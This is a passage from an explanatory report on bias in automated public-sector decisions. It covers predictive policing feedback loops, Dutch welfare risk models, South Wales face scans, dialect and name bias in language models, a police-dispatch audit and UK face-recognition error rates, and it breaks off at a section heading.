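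Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyzed such loops mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their model, a small real difference in crime between areas can eventually send almost all patrols to one of them. They distinguish crimes that residents report from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Residents' reports don't depend on where police patrol, so they weaken the loop but don't eliminate it. The researchers propose giving less weight to crimes that officers discover because a prediction sent them there.

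Lum and Isaac tested the idea with real records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, to drug offenses recorded by police in Oakland, California. A national health survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city, and that Black and white residents used drugs at similar rates. The algorithm nevertheless directed police to a few neighborhoods and would have exposed Black people to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people. When the researchers simulated officers finding 20% more crime in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted an even higher likelihood of crime there.

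This was a simulation, and drug offenses are an unusually favorable case for it because police find most of them by looking for them, whereas burglary victims usually call the police. PredPol's makers said their product did not use drug arrests.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a more reassuring result from a field experiment in Los Angeles that randomly alternated between patrol maps drawn by an algorithm and maps drawn by human analysts. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, so the result should be read with care, though random assignment strengthens it. A larger limitation is that the trial only compared the algorithm with the analysts. If both relied on the same skewed history, they would produce similarly skewed arrests, and the trial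 would find no difference. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased in the short run, but it can't show that either map matched where crime occurred.

There is therefore little evidence of a complete feedback loop in ordinary use, in which predictions change patrols and those patrols change later predictions. However, the conditions for one are common. Amnesty International UK found that every police force in Wales has used geographic crime prediction, profiling or risk prediction tools.

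### Choosing the features: two Dutch cases

Officials can also introduce bias directly through the inputs they choose for a system. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities' risk model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's investigation found that applicants without it received higher risk scores. In 2020, the national data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authorities' wider campaign against fraud affected tens of thousands of families, many of whom faced demands to repay money they could not afford, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

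The authorities had a reason to know something about nationality, because a foreign parent's right to the benefit can depend on residence status. But checking a permit to decide whether a particular person qualifies is different from using nationality to predict dishonesty.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud investigation. The model took in 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, the length of their last relationship and whether they played sports. Some were caseworkers' opinions, such as how good the person was at persuading others. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and published an analysis with *WIRED* in 2023. Scores tended to be higher for women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch. The model had no column for nationality, but Rotterdam's Court of Audit had warned in 2021 that information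 such as language skills could stand in for ethnic background.

The labels were also a problem because they came from about 12,700 earlier investigations, and the city had not chosen all of the people it investigated at random. Investigators had more chances to find a mistake in someone's paperwork when they looked harder.

### Choosing the people: face scans in South Wales

A matching system compares whichever faces an officer gives it. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a person with a phone app, which compares the picture with police databases. South Wales Police used this on 257 adults and 14 children, including two under ten, in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* report on the force's internal figures. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned and about 7% of the area's population.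 Big Brother Watch (2026), the campaign group that obtained the figures, instead reports that almost one in four scans were of Black or Asian people.

Police don't deal with a random sample of residents, so arrests may be a better comparison than population. Ethnic minority people accounted for 11% of arrests. Relative to population, an ethnic minority resident was about four times as likely as a white resident to be scanned, but the ratio falls to about two and a half when measured against arrests. If the 24% covers all 271 scans, it represents about 65 people, compared with about 30 expected from the arrest figures. The numbers are small, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of that size.

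Arrests are not a neutral benchmark either, because police choose whom to stop and whom to arrest. According to Cardiff University's *Stop and Search* (2022), police in Wales stopped and searched 8 of every 1,000 white people, 16 of every 1,000 Asian people and 56 of every 1,000 Black people in 2020/21. If some of those stops reflected bias, the 11% is inflated, and comparing scans with arrests makes the scanning look fairer than it was.

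The most useful figure would be the number of people in each group whom the police stopped and could not identify, because the rules allow a scan only in that situation. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) and Information Security Impact Assessment* (2024) requires officers to try less intrusive methods first. They must have a ground for the scan, such as suspicion of an offense or an immediate risk of serious harm. The person must also be unable to give their details, have refused to give them, or be reasonably suspected of giving false ones.

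Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because these rules count a language barrier as being unable to give details, although officers are supposed to try a translation service before they scan. Prejudice could also contribute, because an officer has to judge whether a name sounds false. The published figures can't separate these explanations. The assessment also doesn't examine how the encounter began, because it states that police powers to stop people are outside its scope.

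The force acknowledged that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said that supervisors review the scans. Big Brother Watch had made the same complaint about data from an earlier trial in December 2024. In November 2026, London's Metropolitan Police began its own trial with 100 officers.

More accurate face recognition would not change whom the officers scan, and it might strengthen a feedback loop. In South Wales, an arrest followed in 48% of the cases where the app found a match. Police photograph the people they arrest, and the app searches custody photographs, so a group that officers scan more often will gradually become easier to find.

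### Does deleting race or nationality remove the bias?

After a case like the Dutch benefits scandal, the natural response is to delete the nationality column. The reasoning is that a system cannot penalise people for their nationality if it has no record of it, so its results will not be biased against foreigners.

Deleting the nationality column is worthwhile because it stops a scoring system from penalising people for their nationality, in the sense of adding points because of the entry in that column. If the Dutch tax authorities had left nationality out, two families whose files differed only in nationality would have received the same score.

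Deleting a protected trait from the data may not prevent bias, because other features often carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender, and a browsing history, whose entries reveal more together than individually. It also describes how to measure the remaining information by training a second model to predict the deleted trait from the other features. The more accurate the predictions, the less information the deletion has removed. *Bias in AI systems* notes the same problem in credit scoring, where discrimination through proxies can continue after lenders remove the protected traits.

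An invented example shows how much bias can remain after nationality is deleted from the data. An office has 1,000 claimants, of whom 200 are immigrants, and 5% of each group commits fraud. Caseworkers have been harsh on immigrants and recorded fraud in 20% of immigrants' cases, while correctly recording it in 5% of everyone else's. A model that is given nationality will learn those two rates, a gap of 15 percentage points. The office deletes nationality but keeps a record of who moved house in the past year, which includes 160 of the 200 immigrants and 160 of the 800 others.

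| | Immigrants | Others | Recorded as fraud | Score the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved house | 160 | 160 | 40 of 320 | 12.5% |
| Did not move | 40 | 640 | 40 of 680 | 5.9% |

Immigrants now receive an average score of 11.2% and everyone else 7.2%, so deletion has cut the gap from 15 points to 4. But each additional feature that helps to distinguish immigrants, such as language or type of housing, can widen the gap again. The 160 other claimants who moved house have also come under suspicion because caseworkers treated immigrants unfairly.

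The last step of the argument, that a system's results aren't biased because it doesn't use nationality, assumes that the labels are fair. The Northside and Southside model is a counterexample. It never received anyone's race, but if most Black residents live in Southside, most of them will get the district's doubled risk scores. Removing the district as well as race would help, but the model would still receive the long arrest records that some people built up under heavy policing.

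Ceccon and colleagues tested which faults in training data do the most harm. Using seven datasets, they removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data in some runs, and changed the group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones in others. They also varied the strength of the proxies, then tested the models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation mattered less than researchers usually suppose, while biased labels combined with proxies could do far more harm. One weakness is that the test data included records of recidivism, which may themselves contain label bias. Still, the result counts against the common remedy of collecting more data on the disadvantaged group. An office that responds to a bias against immigrants by collecting more files on them may be adding to the harmful labels.

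The argument also assumes that deleting the trait has no drawbacks. Without the trait, nobody can compare error rates between groups. The trait can also help to correct the labels. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build the measurement error into the model. In one of their examples, people without health insurance have to be sicker before a doctor diagnoses their diabetes. A model that includes this fact can estimate who has the disease rather than who has a diagnosis. In the kind of situation Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe, where dropping a feature helps, this approach can work better than dropping it.

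The correction only works if someone knows roughly how large the measurement error is. In the Northside case, they would need to know that police miss 70% of offenses. If the error depends on a protected trait, the correction needs that trait as an input, which Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge may conflict with disparate treatment law. One way to ease the conflict is to keep the trait in a separate file that reviewers can use for testing but the model can't use for scoring.

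### Are the officials any better?

The problems described above would be a weak argument against using a model if the official it replaced were even more biased. The people whose decisions skewed the records will keep making decisions if the office rejects the model. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge a long line of research in which statistical risk assessments outperformed expert judgment at many prediction tasks.

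The best evidence on civil liberties comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues analyzed more than 750,000 cases from New York City, where judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. They trained a model to predict this and compared its choices with the judges'. They estimated that the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. It could have made similar gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

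The researchers had to deal with selective labels, because no one knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. They relied on differences in leniency among judges who receive similar cases. The defendants whom lenient judges released provide some evidence about those whom strict judges jailed.

One reply is that such comparisons favor the machine. Guerdan and colleagues observe that studies usually score people and models against whatever label the data contain, although the people may have been pursuing a broader goal. A parole officer who knows that Southside is heavily policed, and discounts its arrests, would be right about offending but would score worse on a test that counts rearrests than a model trained to predict them. This problem affects the New York study less than most, because courts record missed appearances themselves and police patrols have little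 effect on those records. But the defendants were all people whom police had chosen to arrest, and the gains are estimates from past cases. In practice, judges may overrule a model, and they may do so more readily for some defendants than for others.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on the source of the label. The New York model was trained on what defendants did after their release, so its predictions could help correct judges' errors. A welfare model trained on caseworkers' own findings provides much less information for correcting their errors. It may still be more consistent than the caseworkers, because it averages out their individual moods and quirks, but any prejudice they share will remain.

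Once someone finds a model's bias, it can be easier to repair than bias in people. Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the disparity by changing what their model predicted, and no training course could be expected to do the same for thousands of doctors. The researchers could make this change because the hospital's files also contained a better measure of illness. An office without such a measure can't tell from its own records whether its model or its officials are less biased.

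## Bias that language models inherit from human text and ratings

Language models learn prejudice from human writing. Developers then use ratings to correct the models, but this removes only part of the prejudice. The rest can affect how a model assesses an emergency call or an applicant's letter for an official.

### How a model learns associations

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and adjusts after its errors. To predict well, it has to learn which words tend to appear together. It learns that "nurse" often appears near "she" in the same way it learns that "salt" appears near "pepper".

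Researchers measure how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log [ P(both words) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word)) ]

Suppose that in a collection of a million passages, 1,000 mention a certain nationality and 2,000 contain the word "lazy". If the two were unrelated, about two passages would contain both. If eight do, that is four times as many, and a model that predicts these passages well will treat "lazy" as four times as likely in a passage that mentions the nationality as in passages generally. The eight may include jokes, insults and articles that condemn the stereotype.

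In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PMI to find when models acquire such associations. They tested more than 780 versions of open models, saved at successive points in training, on pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model counts as biased if it tends to assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. In one small model, this bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. The model's preferences were unrelated to the word pairings in its training text before training began, but were related to them after 2,000 steps and through all the later stages.

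Leaving out a suspect source of text did not reliably reduce bias. Removing Reddit from the training data reduced gender bias, but racial bias rose on one test and fell on another. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the tests measured which sentences a model preferred, not how it would make decisions about people. Still, the result fits how pretraining works, because a model that predicted human text perfectly would also reproduce the prejudices in it.

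### What ratings remove and what they leave

After pretraining, developers adjust the model with human ratings. People compare answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores far more answers than people could. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this training approximates:

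new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the pretrained model by a factor set by its reward, so two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio. Suppose a pretrained model, after reading a sentence in some dialect, is twice as likely to call the speaker "lazy" as "diligent". Raters have marked down insults against named races, but they never saw this dialect, and the reward model gives both words the same score. The adjusted model will still be twice as likely to say "lazy" as "diligent".

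Reward models also inherit biases from the pretrained language models that developers usually build them from. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same ratings. When scoring answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

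*Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models predicted people's preferences less accurately for texts in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, than for texts in mainstream English. Accuracy was 0.04 lower on average, likely because the rating data contain little of the dialect. Pretraining data also contain little of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found the dialect in as little as 0.007% of the documents in one major training dataset and no more than 0.18% in others. Filters meant to remove toxic or low-quality text disproportionately discard text in the dialect.

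In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this kind of adjustment. When they asked the model directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative things, its agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked it to match the words itself, the share of answers linking "black" to the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no preference.

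The researchers argue that the adjusted model read "black" as a color and so did not apply the caution it had learned about race. To support this, they altered a smaller Llama model internally so that it treated the word as a race, which cut the biased share from 97.3% to 71.2%. But their explanation also makes the 91.4% figure less alarming, because a model that reads "black" as a color may be repeating expressions such as "black mark" rather than judging people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5%, a preference in the opposite direction. The result with names is more relevant to official files, which often contain names.

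### Dialect prejudice in old and new models

The best-known evidence that ratings can miss a prejudice comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. They gave a model one version at a time, without mentioning race, and measured how likely it was to describe the speaker with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". A second set of comparisons, using unrelated tweets in each dialect, gave consistent results.

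The researchers also gave the models hypothetical trials in which the defendant's words were the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In prompts where the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

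To measure the effect of human ratings, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without them, with GPT-3.5. They scored the words each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when the prompt used African American English without naming the group, a change small enough to be due to chance.

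Courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. Developers have also replaced all five model families in the study (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4).

The prejudice persists in later models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. On average, the models were 30.5 percentage points less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English. This result comes from only 15 pairs of texts, but the gap was in the same direction for all 19 models. Sixteen of them also rated the writer as less intelligent. The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone, but it is weaker evidence of prejudice because a model may only be reporting which kind of English employers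 treat as formal. A lower intelligence rating is harder to defend when the content is the same.

Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts than when they rate each one alone. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate two dialect versions of each tweet for traits such as politeness and intelligence. When the models rated each version alone, most differences between the dialects were small to moderate. When they rated the two versions side by side, the differences generally grew, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialect in the prompt did not remove the bias and often increased it. An office that asks a model to rank applicants is asking for this kind of side-by-side comparison.

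### Newer models often favor minority names

Tests that use names instead of dialect now tend to give the opposite result. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models fictitious applications for about 6,000 real job openings. The two applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans, and the model had to say whether to call the applicant. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. A positive gap means that it favored white names:

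| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favored white names. An earlier field experiment with large American employers found a 1.6-point gap in favor of white names, so on this test most new models come closer to equal treatment than those employers did. On gender, GPT-3.5 favored men, and later models favored women or showed no gap.

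This is the best evidence that the old pattern has disappeared from name-based hiring decisions, although only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024. Names can still affect individual decisions when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4 mini gave the two applications different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), favoring the White name in 871 and the Black name in 904. The rate for GPT-3.5 was lower, at 5.8%. Some of these differences may be random, but an applicant rejected because of a name has been treated arbitrarily even if neither race loses out overall.

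Törnberg found the same reversal. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, but 18 of the 19 rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected on the test that auditors run most often and did not correct the others. That would explain the pattern, but nobody has shown it by comparing how the models were trained.

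### Why studies disagree

Names and dialect signal identity differently, and models can respond to them in opposite ways. The models Törnberg tested favored Black names but penalized African American English when answering the same question about hiring. A welfare applicant's file could contain both, and a study of names alone can't show which would have more influence. Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused requests more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused requests in dialect. The study used only one scripted request for each dialect, so the wording may have mattered as much as the dialect.

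Bias also depends on the task. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favored African American, female and younger people when making decisions, but showed little bias when summarizing texts. The GPT-3.5 result contradicts Gao and colleagues, who found that the model favored white men. The two studies used different questions and may also have used different versions of the model.

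Background information can bring out a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four models showed minimal bias in a bare hiring prompt but favored Black and female candidates once the prompt included realistic details about the company.

Results also vary by model and group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) counted decisions for and against people of different groups in moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.2 decided against Hispanic people more often than for them, by 15.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored Muslims by 7.3 points. Most of the other gaps for these two models were under five points. Someone who tested only how Claude treated Black people would have found a gap of 1.4 points and might have concluded that the model was unbiased.

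### The police dispatch audit

Some American emergency call centers already use AI to sort non-emergency calls. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested how language models would rank calls to the police. They adapted a scale that real dispatchers use:

1. OMEGA: no officer needs to respond.
2. ALPHA: a routine matter that is not urgent.
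3. BRAVO: a past crime, or a possible danger that nobody has witnessed.
4. DELTA: a crime that is happening or has just happened, so officers must go immediately.
5. ECHO: a specific, immediate danger that needs specialized personnel.

The researchers wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. The calls in a pair differed in one detail. In the religion pairs, only one version mentioned a person's turban, hijab, kufi or Muslim name. In the gender pairs, the two versions swapped a woman and a man. In the race pairs, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other did not mention race. Eleven models rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

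In the six scenarios where violence was under way, such as a stabbing, the detail hardly mattered. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.015 of a level, compared with 0.207 in the other nine scenarios, where the right priority was open to judgment. All 34 cases in which a model's average moved by half a level or more came from those nine.

Here are the average shifts across the 11 models, in levels. A plus sign means that the detail made the call more urgent:

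| Call | Detail | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag at a subway station | Muslim appearance or name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man loiters near a monument | Muslim appearance or name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Stranger follows the caller at night | Woman instead of man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Neighbor has bruises after screaming | Woman instead of man | +0.091 | +0.202 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | "Black man" | +0.116 | +0.062* |
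| Man follows the caller at night | "Black man" | −0.220 | −0.110* |
| Bicycle theft | "Black man" | −0.029* | +0.022* |

*Not statistically significant in the audit's own tests.

If every change were a single level, the first figure would mean that a Muslim appearance or name raised at least 38 in 100 English calls about an abandoned bag by one level. Nine of the 11 models shifted upward. An upward shift harms liberty because armed officers would arrive sooner on account of a man's clothing or name. A downward shift can also do harm if a caller in danger has to wait.

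Religious appearance changed the ratings most, by an average of 0.193 levels in either direction, compared with 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. This ranking may partly reflect differences between the stories, because only the religion scenarios included an abandoned bag and a man loitering near a monument, both of which resemble reports of terrorism. Three extreme results also raised the religion average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its rating of the monument call by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin, and DeepSeek V3.2 lowered its rating by 1.53 in Mandarin. Without these results, the religion average would be about 0.15, still the highest of the three.

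Gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154) as in English (0.079), while racial bias was about half as large (0.055 in Mandarin and 0.109 in English). The shifts for religious appearance were slightly smaller in Mandarin. An agency that tested only in English would have underestimated the gender bias facing Mandarin speakers. But the translator also moved the stories to Chinese places and institutions, so language may not be the only cause.

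The design has a more serious problem with race because the audit compared versions that mentioned a "Black man" with versions that gave no description, instead of with versions that mentioned a "white man". Suppose a model rates the urgency of the call about being followed at an average of 3.5 with no description, 3.3 with "Black man" and 3.1 with "white man". The audit would report that mentioning a Black man lowered the urgency, even though the model treats a Black suspect as more urgent than a white one. The −0.220 in the table therefore can't show that the models favor Black suspects, nor can the +0.116 show prejudice against them. The religion scenarios have the same problem because no version gave the man a baseball cap or a cross. The gender comparison avoids it by comparing a woman directly with a man.

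The number of ratings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the same input should give nearly the same answer every time. The 30 runs used ten versions of the call with different openings and closings, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", and each version was run three times. If the repeats were identical, there were only ten observations, not 30, and the standard errors were too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A result reported at p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference once in a thousand tries, would then have a p-value of about 0.06. The shift for "Black man" in the English call about being followed is one such result. Even ten may be too high a count, because the versions differed only in their openings and closings.

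The contrast between clear and ambiguous calls is the best-supported finding, because it appears in all three categories. The figures for particular models are already dated, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all released newer generations than the audited GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Stereotypes in everyday decisions by agents

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks such as booking appointments or filling in forms. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in ordinary choices. They took activities from an official survey of how Americans spend their time. For each activity, they had GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, write a scenario with two reasonable options. The model then played 20 invented people from each racial,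 gender or political group and chose an option for each person.

The researchers found 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly, covering all 17 of the survey's main categories. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did. In almost half of the scenarios, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice. Native American and Pacific Islander characters used formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. If a real agent made the same assumption about its user, it might speak to an officer instead of opening a numbered case, leaving the user with less of a record for a later complaint.

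These numbers don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. If a scenario produced no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could write up to three more. With four attempts at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce a significant difference for up to 19% of the combinations of activity and trait. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the cases, because when the researchers ran 306 of them on two other models, the groups' choices came out in the same order in 92.8% of cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% on Qwen3.8-Max. Those runs reused the same characters, so any stereotypes that GPT-5.4 had written into their backgrounds would have carried over. The models were also playing members of a group, which is a different task from judging a real person.

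The researchers then showed pairs of cases to 500 American adults and asked which one deserved priority for review. On pairs that many people saw, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But taken together, the 8,010 choices did separate some cases from the rest. People gave priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases in which every member of a group had acted alike. The size of the difference between groups mattered only in cases about politics. The highest-ranked case was about socializing before a job interview, and the lowest was about reading to a child for longer at bedtime. Cases about gender generally ranked below the others.

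Some participants didn't object to a stereotype because they believed it. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". The people whose ratings train language models probably disagree in the same way, and a rater who finds a stereotype realistic has no reason to rate it lower.

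## Errors from misreading data: faces, speech and documents

A system can misread its data even if nobody involved is prejudiced and every label is correct. These errors become a bias when they affect some people more often than others.

Systems misread some groups more often than others partly because training lowers the total number of errors, regardless of which group they affect. Suppose a developer trains a system on 95,000 pictures of one group and 5,000 of another. If an adjustment corrects errors on 1% of the first group's pictures but introduces errors on 10% of the second's, it removes 950 errors and adds 500. The total falls by 450, so training keeps the adjustment.

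Poor recording can also cause errors. A camera set for pale skin loses detail in a dark face before any software receives the picture. If clerks spell one Arabic name three ways, a program that links records will treat one claimant as three people. A system may also be used on people unlike those its builders had in mind, such as the children whom South Wales Police scanned with a phone app.

Some of the best evidence that a face recognition system's errors can depend on where it was developed comes from NIST, the US measurement agency. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photographs show the same person. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Most algorithms had more false positives on East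 Asian faces than on Eastern European ones, but several algorithms developed in China did not. The obvious explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more Chinese faces, but NIST could not confirm this because it did not have the training data.

### How software compares two faces

The template that software makes from a face contains hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Many systems compare templates *a* and *b* by cosine similarity:

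similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the templates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose four different people have these templates, all of length 1:

| Person | Template |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| D | (−0.8, −0.6) |

A and B have a similarity of 0, while C and D have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If the threshold is 0.8, a search for C will return D. This can happen when the training pictures include many people like A and B but few like C and D. The software learns to distinguish the first pair but places the second pair close together.

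The size of the database matters too, because each search compares the new face with every stored photograph. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, the chance that a search of N photographs returns at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.999999^N. That is about 16% for 180,000 photographs. With 19 million photographs, a wrong match is almost certain, and a search returns 19 on average. A larger database therefore needs a higher threshold for declaring a match.

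Some strangers look alike, and so do some relatives. Grother's slides on face recognition list twins and siblings among the causes of high similarity scores between different people.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and one with a threshold "identification". British police searches have features of both, because the software applies a threshold and officers then judge the candidates.

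### The test of the Police National Database

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, usually with pictures from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. The searches use version 5.5 of a program made by Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes the test. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, shots from a police phone and a digital camera, and selfies. The database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes.

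They then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style portrait in the database, to test whether the software would find it, and 3,914 without it, where any match would be false. The false positive identification rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when the person was not there to find. The rates that newspapers quoted, 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, all belong to a threshold of 0.8. For every 1,000 searches for someone who is not in the database, they amount to 0.4, 40 and 55 searches with a false result. Other thresholds gave very different figures:

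| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Right person found, when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 | 99.8% |

*The four middle columns give searches with a false result per 1,000 searches for someone not in the database.*

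The figure for Black subjects at 0.8 combines 99 false results per 1,000 for women with 4 for men. A test that reported results by ethnicity and by sex, but not for the two combined, would not have shown how high the rate was for Black women.

There is strong evidence that the software produces false matches more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, since chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries. The size of the gap is much less certain. Critics often say that a false match is 100 times more likely for an Asian or Black face, but that ratio depends on a white rate of 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, which is what a single false match among all the white volunteers' searches would produce. A second false match would have roughly halved the ratio.

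The ratio can also mislead about harm. At a threshold of 0.8, false results were nearly 140 times as common for Black subjects as for white subjects, a difference of 55 per 1,000 searches. At 0.7, they were 4.4 times as common, but the difference was 394 per 1,000 searches. Someone who looked only at the ratios would conclude that lowering the threshold made the system fairer.

### Who bears the false matches

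A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the unknown person in the picture, so the harm also depends on whose pictures police submit.

The laboratory recalculated its results as if the submitted pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, white men would account for 69% of the searches but 29% of the false top matches. Asian men would account for 7% of the searches and 27% of the false top matches, and Black women for 1% and 9%. The laboratory also found that the mix of submitted pictures can affect who appears on the lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

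These rates don't carry over directly to police work, because the real database is about 100 times as large as the test one and its groups differ in size. If it resembles the arrest figures, it holds about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test database did, and more than 400 times as many of white men. At the same threshold, false matches would then be more common for everyone, and the ratio between groups would probably be smaller.

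The test photographs were also unusually good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that officers were submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### Why police went back to the lower threshold

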